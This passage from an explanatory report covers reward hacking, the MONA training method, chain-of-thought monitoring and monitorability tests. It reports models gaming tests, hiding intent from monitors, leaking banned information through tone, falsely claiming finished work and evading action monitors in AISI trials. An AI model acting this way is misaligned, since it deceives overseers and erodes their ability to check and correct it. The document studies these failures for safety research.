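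That is roughly what happened outside mathematics. In tasks where AI agents use tools, whether a step is good or bad often makes no difference to the result. The same small model's average accuracy in finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% on these tasks.

The trained judge is as opaque as any other step scorer, but it has been tested on errors that people had already found. The test results are better evidence of its reliability than its training alone. However, those errors were unintentional, and a solution written to fool the judge might be quite different.

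### What it costs to learn from outcomes alone

Many researchers assumed that outcome supervision needs far more data, since one grade for a long solution doesn't show which step deserved it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. In their setting, the outcome reward is the sum of hidden step rewards:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

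A learner sees only the totals for n solutions, and looks for the rule for grading steps whose totals fit best. When this rule predicts the average total reward of a new model, its error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of grading rules the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of the new model's probability of taking an action to that of the model that produced the data.

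The result is surprising because C can be small. Suppose a corridor has 20 junctions, and both turns at each junction lead to the next one. The old model turns left half the time, and the new model always turns left. The new model is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the old one to follow the all-left route, and earlier methods seemed to need data in proportion to that ratio. But at any one junction, the new model is only twice as likely to turn left, so C is 2.

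However, the amount of data in the bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, and the saving occurs only when different routes lead to the same situation, as they do in the corridor. For a language model, a situation usually means everything written so far. In that case only one route leads to each situation, so C is as large as the factor for whole routes.

Jia and colleagues also studied how developers can turn outcomes into step rewards. A developer has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 40% of the time before a step and 70% after it, the step's *advantage* is 0.3. They proved that rewarding the advantage leads to the best possible model, whereas rewarding the success rate after the step can lead to a worse one. That rate may be high because of earlier steps, while the advantage measures only the improvement from the step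 itself.

All this concerns how efficiently a model can learn to earn the reward, and it provides very little assurance. A learned rule that adds 0.2 to every first-step grade and subtracts 0.2 from every second-step grade predicts all the totals perfectly, even though every grade is wrong. As Fan and colleagues point out, a model can also recover from a mistaken step and finish with the right answer, so a useful step isn't necessarily a correct one. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes the measured reward is correct. If a model has found a way to score well that its developers would hate, outcome supervision will reinforce that behavior, and more data will reinforce it further.

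### Approval that ignores results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through several actions that only work together. For example, a model might weaken a test and later benefit from the weak test.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it credits an early action for rewards that arrive later. At each step, it favours the action with the highest

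reward now + expected later rewards

MONA instead favours the action with the highest

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer has to make it without seeing what the action actually leads to. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, and the rewards are:

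| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Easy tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward across all steps. MONA trains the model to write tests using only the reward for that step, which is the same for easy and thorough tests, so the model doesn't learn to prefer easy ones. If the overseer also approved of thoroughness, the model would learn to write thorough tests under MONA.

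The model can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer sees the value of each action in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval but not later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof concerns what the training rewards, so it holds however opaque the model is, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise a scheme to prevent it.

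### Easy tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three small settings. In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, as in the example. With ordinary training, its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. It had learned to write simple tests that hacky code could pass. The model trained with MONA also tried this during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it. That model's measured reward was lower, and its code was better.

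In the second setting, the model assessed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

After ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing, yet the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. Its summaries conveyed the nationality through their tone. Two applications described the same 38-year-old teacher, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described her finances positively when she was Welsh, the nationality the data favoured, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. This is leakage, as when a concept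 score carries more information than its name indicates, except that here the intermediate value is ordinary prose. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions of the ordinarily trained model, but not those of the model trained with MONA.

Training against the monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, and it still put the information in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

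The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then score twice, but a MONA agent did not. With random errors added to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan a few moves ahead to do well, but even when the errors were large, it solved the task without cheating at some planning distance.

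Approval stops working if it depends on results. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model in training soon learned to pass the nationality to this copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. An overseer has to judge whether an action looks like a good idea, even when it would be easy to wait for the result.

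### What MONA gives up

A model trained to take only steps whose value people can foresee will miss other good steps. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes did limited damage, and suggested trying better monitoring first. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans nobody can evaluate.

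MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. The programming model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step as large as an overseer can accurately judge, and no larger. The model still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer, and if the overseer is an AI model, somebody needs evidence that it is hard to fool. The proof covers only incentives from this training, so a model that had picked up unwanted goals elsewhere could still pursue them over many steps.

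This would give a ministry real but limited assurance. The ministry could know that training had never rewarded its model for a scheme whose benefits came later, even if it knew nothing else about how the model works.

### When the reasoning text earns the reward

Process supervision rewards what a model writes on the way to an answer. Developers could also use it to try to remove bad intentions, by lowering the reward when a model writes something like "I'll just make the tests pass without fixing the bug". Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that was learning to program. A second model read its reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. Light pressure helped a little, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

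Google appears to have measured the same effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

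In a comparable run where the reward calculation no longer included the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The training pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change in the other run, though these are only two runs.

The selection argument for process supervision would predict this. The penalty selected for reasoning that looked innocent, because it could measure only how the reasoning looked. Penalising a bad plan in the written reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has abandoned the plan.

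### Grading the reasoning by accident

Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe OpenAI's commitment not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. The commitment has been hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally let the models that graded some of its training runs read the reasoning of the models they were grading. OpenAI discovered this when it built a tool to search past training for the mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

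OpenAI concluded that its accident had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grades. In a test, monitors also detected misbehaviour from the reasoning about equally well throughout the affected training. Redwood Research, which saw a draft and discussed it with OpenAI's staff, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

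The remaining 20% comes from effects too rare for those tests to find. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader marked it down only then. The share of all attempts affected would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. Nobody would see this in the average grades, and the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

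Even fifteen in a million can add up to a lot of training, because frontier training runs are enormous. In a similar calculation, the reviewer guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's run might have included ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If 1.5% of them went to the affected grader and the reasoning changed 1% of its grades, training would have put pressure on the reasoning across 1.5 billion tokens, more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had, and found no substantial change. But these experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, not how quickly a model stops making a rare confession, which the reviewer wanted OpenAI to test.

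The reviewer also noted that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Outsiders who trust the reasoning text are therefore relying partly on OpenAI's own account of its training.

Even if a developer never grades a model's reasoning, deliberately or by accident, other parts of training could make it reveal less, and they may be a bigger threat than grading. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on any habit of concealment. Rewarding only the final output can also change the written reasoning, because the same network writes both. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning text contains.

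Some training pressure on the reasoning text may help, however. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. A plan to cheat is highly informative about an output that cheats, so the reward doesn't favour innocent-looking text. But reasoning can predict an output without giving the real motive for it, as the loan model's tone predicted its decisions.

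## Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble

Developers can read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test, even when they leave that reasoning out of the model's reward. This practice, called chain-of-thought monitoring, replaces the question "is the model misbehaving?" with smaller questions about individual passages. In the simplest version, one suspicious passage raises an alarm.

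Another opaque model usually reads the written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The regress argument therefore applies to the monitor as well as to the model it monitors. But researchers can set up cases where they know whether the model cheated, and count how often the monitor detects the cheating.

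A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face shows why developers care about monitoring a model's written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents, but the monitor was not running at the time.

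### Why the text might show what drives an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it writes something. In a standard model, a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as the token just written. For a longer calculation, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper.

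Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do at most one step of a task, and the task has 1,000 steps that must happen in order. The model needs at least

1,000 / 100 = 10

passes through its layers, so it has to carry results forward in writing at least nine times. A monitor can look for them there.

This is the necessity argument for reading a model's reasoning, which Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used in 2025 to distinguish reasoning that works as *computation* from *rationalisation*, which justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. If an official asks whether a report on school meals looks sound, a model may settle on "yes" immediately and then write plausible reasons for it. If the official asks for the average change in attendance across 96 districts, weighted by enrolment, the model probably needs the running totals it writes down. Emmons and colleagues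 found that models told to evade a monitor struggled to do so when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning.

Even for hard tasks, the argument implies only that the text contains information the model uses. The model could write that information in a form nobody else can read, or include its calculations but omit its motive.

Reading a model's reasoning offers no protection on easy tasks, and some misbehaviour is very easy. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks they could not complete, for instance because every tool failed or an image was missing. Some models claimed to have finished, and sometimes their reasoning gave no sign of the lie. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the only misses the researchers found seemed to come from labelling mistakes, not from uninformative reasoning. The difference may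 be that falsely claiming to have finished takes very little reasoning.

### Planted hints and altered questions

Nobody can follow a model's computation well enough to check directly whether its written reasoning is faithful to it, so researchers use indirect tests.

In the most common test of whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

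The test measures whether a model's written reasoning mentions one particular influence. If the reasoning leaves out the professor, the rest of it may still be accurate. The reasoning may also mention the professor but misdescribe how the model used the hint, for example by stating that "the professor's view is consistent with my calculation" when the model would not have done that calculation without the hint.

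Another test is whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. Suppose a model rejects a report, and its written reason is that the study covered only 12 schools. A reader would expect it to accept an otherwise identical report that covered 1,200. If the model rejects that one too, the number of schools did not decide the matter, or at least not on its own. Researchers can repeat this with many altered questions and count how often readers predict the answer correctly, a measure known as *counterfactual simulatability*. Chen and another group of colleagues, who proposed it for language models in 2023, found that explanations people considered plausible were no better for making these predictions than less plausible ones.

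This test is broader than planting a hint, because the researchers don't have to guess in advance which influence the model will hide. They still have to choose which alterations to try, though, and they won't discover that the author's nationality matters if they never think to change it. Correct predictions also don't prove that the reasoning matches the computation, since two different methods can give the same answers to every question in the test.

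### What a monitor needs from the text

Guan and colleagues define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from all the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French. A monitor that can't process French would get no information from that reasoning, even though the reasoning is complete.

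Written reasoning can also be easy to monitor without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it already knows the answer. The text is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. The researchers consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or even impossible to measure.

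Davies and Bearman partly disagree. They list five conditions for useful monitoring: the reasoning has to exist and be necessary for complex tasks, people have to be able to read it, it has to be faithful, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and the text has to add to what the monitor could learn from actions alone. They keep faithfulness in the list because readable text helps only if it matches what the model did.

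The multiplication example understates how much the faithfulness requirement matters. A monitor can fill in a missing arithmetic fact from its own knowledge, but it can't fill in a missing motive. A monitor that looks for bad intentions therefore needs the written reasoning to be faithful about those intentions, which a misbehaving model would have most reason to leave out.

### Three ways to find out whether a monitor works

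To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model actually did. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations that establish this in three ways.

*Intervention* evaluations change something in the model's input and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model's behaviour. The planted hint is the simplest case. More realistic versions add a patient's own guess to a medical question, or personal details, such as a user's gender, to the memory a model uses when giving advice. The monitor is always told that the change was present, even when it wasn't, so it has to rely on the model's output to distinguish the two cases.

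Some models would have picked the hinted answer anyway, and nobody can say which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model guesses among four options and picks D 25% of the time without a hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D with a probability of

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points. From the two rates alone, the researchers can be sure only that the hint caused at least

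0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of the D answers. (The real share is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%.) They give the monitor full marks for catching cheats if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. If it flags only 40%, it gets 0.40 / 0.71, or about 0.57.

In *process* evaluations, experts list every known way to solve a problem, and the monitor checks whether a model that got the right answer seems to have used one of them. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travelled and how long such particles last on average. The experts listed three ways to solve it, all of which use the theory of relativity. If the model answers correctly but its written reasoning shows none of the three, the written reasoning is missing something important, assuming that the experts haven't overlooked a method and the model hasn't invented one. That assumption becomes less reliable as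 models get better at mathematics and physics.

*Outcome-property* evaluations use tasks in which the result reveals whether the model misbehaved. For example, the researchers asked models to write programs that had to run impossibly fast. If such a program passes its tests, the model must have tampered with them. In one monitorable case, the model considered interfering with the clock that the tests relied on and noted that this was "arguably cheating". In an unmonitorable case, the model tampered with the tests, told the user that it had fixed the problem, and mentioned neither in its reasoning.

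### One score for misses and false alarms

Guan and colleagues combine a monitor's results into a score called *g-mean²*:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves in 900. The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 45 of the honest ones. Its score is

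0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 90% of these runs, since most of them are honest, but its g-mean² would be zero. One that flipped a coin would score 0.25, and one with 99% for both rates would score about 0.98. The score also doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can compare a model that cheats constantly with one that rarely does. (Intervention tests use a slightly modified formula, and process tests count only the true positive rate, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the method was wrong.)

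A score that ignores how often a model cheats can still mislead the people who handle the alarms. If the monitor above watched 100,000 runs, 100 of which involved cheating, it would catch 80 of those and raise 4,995 false alarms, about 62 for every cheating run it caught. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in their tests, and report anecdotally that false alarms have not been a big obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's own programming agents.

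The researchers also had to correct the score. The December 2025 results included a test of whether a model would deliberately answer badly to avoid being withheld from use, and one model seemed to become harder to monitor on this test late in its training. Four months later, the researchers traced most of this to noise. The model had almost stopped answering badly on purpose, so the monitor was mostly judging ordinary mistakes. The original rule kept any problem on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention than without it, which happens about half the time by chance alone. They now take 30 answers to each version of a problem, use 18 to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and compute the score from the other 12.

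### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

A monitor can skip the reasoning and read only the model's *actions*, meaning the commands it sends to tools, the results it gets back and its final answer. Any case for reading the reasoning too depends on how much it adds to what the actions show.

In late 2025, Guan and colleagues reported in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. This held even for monitors that saw only the reasoning, though monitors that saw everything usually did best. Guan and colleagues describe the scores of monitors that didn't see the reasoning as generally quite low, and doubt that people could reliably oversee future systems this way without much better monitors.

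The advantage also grew when a monitor reasoned for longer. This is encouraging for developers who hope to monitor stronger models with weaker, trusted ones, because running a monitor for longer can make up for some of its weakness. However, all the monitors in the study were OpenAI models, which may be unusually good at interpreting other OpenAI models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was the least monitorable of any the researchers compared, while monitors that read only its actions did relatively well.

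Results also differed by type of behaviour. Monitors did badly at noticing when a model sided with a user to please them, which is one of the more common faults people meet in everyday use. Giving monitors more text usually helped, but it occasionally hurt. During some of OpenAI's own training runs, passages in a model's final answer misled the monitors. The model had probably learned to write these passages to score well with the reward model.

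### A jury with the answer key

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a capable monitor finds the information it needs when a model's written reasoning contains it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, they used a jury of three OpenAI models to judge how well other models analysed computer code.

The tested models read short programs and had to say whether each had a security flaw, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Each juror received the program, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer, and judged the three points separately against the reference. A majority vote settled each point, and a fixed rule turned the results into one of three labels: correct, partly correct or incorrect. This process split the judgment twice, by point and by juror.

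For the main model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, the jury chose the same label as a human expert in 25 of 59 cases, an exact accuracy of 0.42. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 0.53. The jury also scored below that baseline for the two larger models that Li and colleagues tried.

When the jury was wrong, it was usually too lenient. Across the three models, human experts had labelled 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury agreed on only four. Under stricter instructions that made jurors quote code to support each point, they called almost nothing correct.

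One failure involved the programming language C, in which a null character marks the end of a piece of text. The model claimed that extra null characters inside the text would make the program set aside too little memory for two copies, causing an overflow. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. If that character comes after 10 others, the program sets aside 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 bytes, which is exactly enough for two copies and an end marker. All three jurors accepted the analysis, which was coherent and used the right vocabulary but was wrong about how the functions behave.

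Li and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which monitor errors were over-represented, so the figure of 0.42 does not show that such juries are usually worse than useless. Accuracy on an ordinary set would probably have been higher. On the easier question of whether an analysis was correct, the jury got 66% right, against a baseline of 53%, though with so few cases this could have been chance. A jury with models from three different companies reached 71%. This is only weak evidence that the first jury's members shared some of their mistakes, because Google's model gave usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases.

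A second human expert, who received the same material as the jury, agreed moderately well with the first, so the text was not too vague to judge. The jury agreed much less with either expert than the experts agreed with each other.

The jury's failure also doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied statements identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was somewhat connected to how it reached its verdicts. The jury could have failed just as badly even if the connection had been perfect, because it had to decide whether the analysis was right, and a model can faithfully report a bad analysis.

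### A perfect monitor that did not need the reasoning

Li and colleagues then looked for the opposite case, in which a monitor succeeds even though the reasoning has not been shown to be faithful. They gave models 398 factual questions, with and without a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. Without the line, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly said that a speech by Pope Urban II mentioning Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. When told that the professor favoured "the reconstruction of trade routes", it switched to that answer.

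In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the professor but switched to the professor's wrong answer when the professor was included. The researchers took 11 of these cases, added 11 in which the answer had not changed, and asked a GPT-5.4 monitor to tell the two groups apart, which it did correctly for all 22.

However, the monitor also had the answer key. The final answer was the professor's in every changed case and the correct one in every other case, so comparing it with the key was enough to score 22 out of 22. The test therefore gives no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor.

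The researchers also tried to find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the professor into a run with one, and measured how far this pushed the model back towards the right answer. In seven such analyses, they found no compact place or pattern that controlled the behaviour. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to locate it. About 73% of the reasoning texts they examined mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show that the opinion worked in the way the text described.

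### Why neither property proves the other

A monitor can succeed even when the model's written reasoning is unfaithful, because it needs only a reliable clue. In the professor test, the final answer was enough. A model might also write "let me double-check the tests" every time it was about to tamper with them. That sentence would be false, but a monitor that had learned the pattern could catch every case.

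A monitor can fail even when the reasoning is faithful, because the reasoning may be in French, or 50,000 words long, or about a point of C programming that the monitor misunderstands. Li and colleagues cite work by Usman Anwar and others that divides a monitor's errors into those that occur because the text lacks the relevant information and those that occur because the monitor fails to extract it. Developers who confuse the two will fix the wrong thing. For example, making the model write longer explanations would have done little for the jury, which already had all the information it needed.

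Li and colleagues imagine a university that uses the 14-billion-parameter model as a tutor. Their evidence suggests that the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a claim of authority, at least in cases like those they tested. But it would have no good grounds for telling students that the written reasoning shows how the tutor reached its answer. Nobody tested whether the final answer depended on the written reasoning at all, though researchers could do so by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

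Better monitors would solve part of the problem. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to do better than their jury, and a monitor that was good enough at C would have rejected the claim about null characters. But once monitors judge code better than human experts do, agreement with the experts no longer proves that the monitors are right. Researchers would have to check the monitors another way, such as by running the supposed attack to see if it works. Where such a test is possible, it is a good answer to the regress argument, because the outcome can be observed directly.

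For the ministry official, a monitor's track record is more useful than how plausible the reasoning sounds. If the monitor has caught 95% of known cheats on similar tasks, the official has a reason to rely on it even if some of the reasoning is unfaithful. That reason weakens if the next model reasons differently from the models the monitor was tested on, as happened in 2026.

### The decline in 2026

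At the end of 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly monitorable. Two of the company's large training runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, although it dipped noticeably partway through one of them. The researchers warned that this might not hold for larger runs.

Nine months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its new model, acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Davies and Bearman). Astra could also complete a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning. That same week, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company could rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he nevertheless treats it as central to OpenAI's safety plans.

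According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though it still considered the reasoning readable, informative and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models.

These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they use different tests. AISI's findings are more useful for comparing models over time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They conclude that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

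One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes.

This weakens the necessity argument, which only covers tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The limit of what a model can do without writing has risen more than sixfold on this measure. A scheme that would take a person half an hour to think through may no longer need to appear in the text. The comparison is rough, since a model may be much better at mathematics problems than at schemes, or the reverse. The test also measures what Astra can do when it cannot write, and a model that can reason without writing may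 still write its reasoning down when allowed to.

AISI's tests also included some that instructed models to leave things out of their reasoning or get past a monitor, and recent models were better at both than earlier ones. The monitor in the second kind of test read only actions. In the least protected simulation, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it succeeded in about

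0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all of them. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Still, if reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to depend more on monitors that read actions, and those seem to be getting worse too. AISI has no figures on how often models do any of this without instructions.

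### Models that think in loops

Larger models can do more between one written token and the next, which may explain part of the decline. A *looped* model could do much more, because it sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. If the 100-layer model described earlier ran through its layers eight times, it could do up to 800 steps in a row without writing anything. The 1,000-step task would then need two passes instead of ten, and the model would have to write down intermediate results only once instead of nine times.

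Press reports suggested that Astra has this kind of design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. They also say that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model reasons entirely in internal numbers, although researchers have built small models that do. Companies have a commercial motive to try, because putting every intermediate result into words is slow and loses information.

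Redwood Research (2026) warns that such designs could rapidly make reasoning much harder to monitor. Agents that send one another internal numbers instead of sentences raise the same concern. Redwood wants companies to publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Outsiders can't easily work this out, because a looped model may still produce a fluent chain of thought while doing less of its reasoning in the text.

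### Ways to make reasoning easier to monitor

Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the output, suggests that developers can reverse some of the decline in informativeness. But it doesn't make the reasoning necessary, so a model that can do a task without written reasoning would be writing an explanation because training rewarded it for explaining. We don't yet know whether such explanations stay informative when a model has something to hide, and the argument that a model needs its written reasoning to do the task no longer helps answer that question.

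A developer can also make the model think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that thought briefly, and it was much easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. They call the extra computing power and slight loss of capability the *monitorability tax*. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for an agent that runs a power station, but hard to justify for one that books restaurants.

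Follow-up questions take less compute, because developers need to ask them only when something looks odd. After a model answered, OpenAI's researchers asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor received the reply without the reasoning behind it. Evidently the models were still more candid in their reasoning than in their replies.

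All of this is easier if outsiders can see how monitorable each new model is. Davies and Bearman proposed one public measure for each of their five conditions and compared these measures with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each measure, but none had reported all five. Davies and Bearman hope that publishing the figures would make companies reluctant to let monitorability fall. Astra is a discouraging precedent, since OpenAI reported the decline in its monitorability, faced considerable criticism, and released the model anyway.

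## Splitting a grade into a rubric's many items

A monitor looks for signs of trouble in how a model works, while a grader judges the quality of the finished work. Many graders now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth some points, and compute the grade from those points instead of choosing it directly. Psychologists studied whether this kind of split improves human judgment decades before language models could grade work.

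### When people estimate by parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, and other quantities, which the researchers then combined.

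The students who answered in parts did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. Splitting the question helped most when they knew least about the subject. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers worked out in parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit has limits. They gave ten questions to 280 people and calculated the typical factor by which the answers were wrong:

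| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| US presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. It did badly on the question about immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and people's errors on the parts were not independent. If someone multiplies two estimates that are both 20% too high, the result is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

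A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and combining the results.

### Rating the traits before the person

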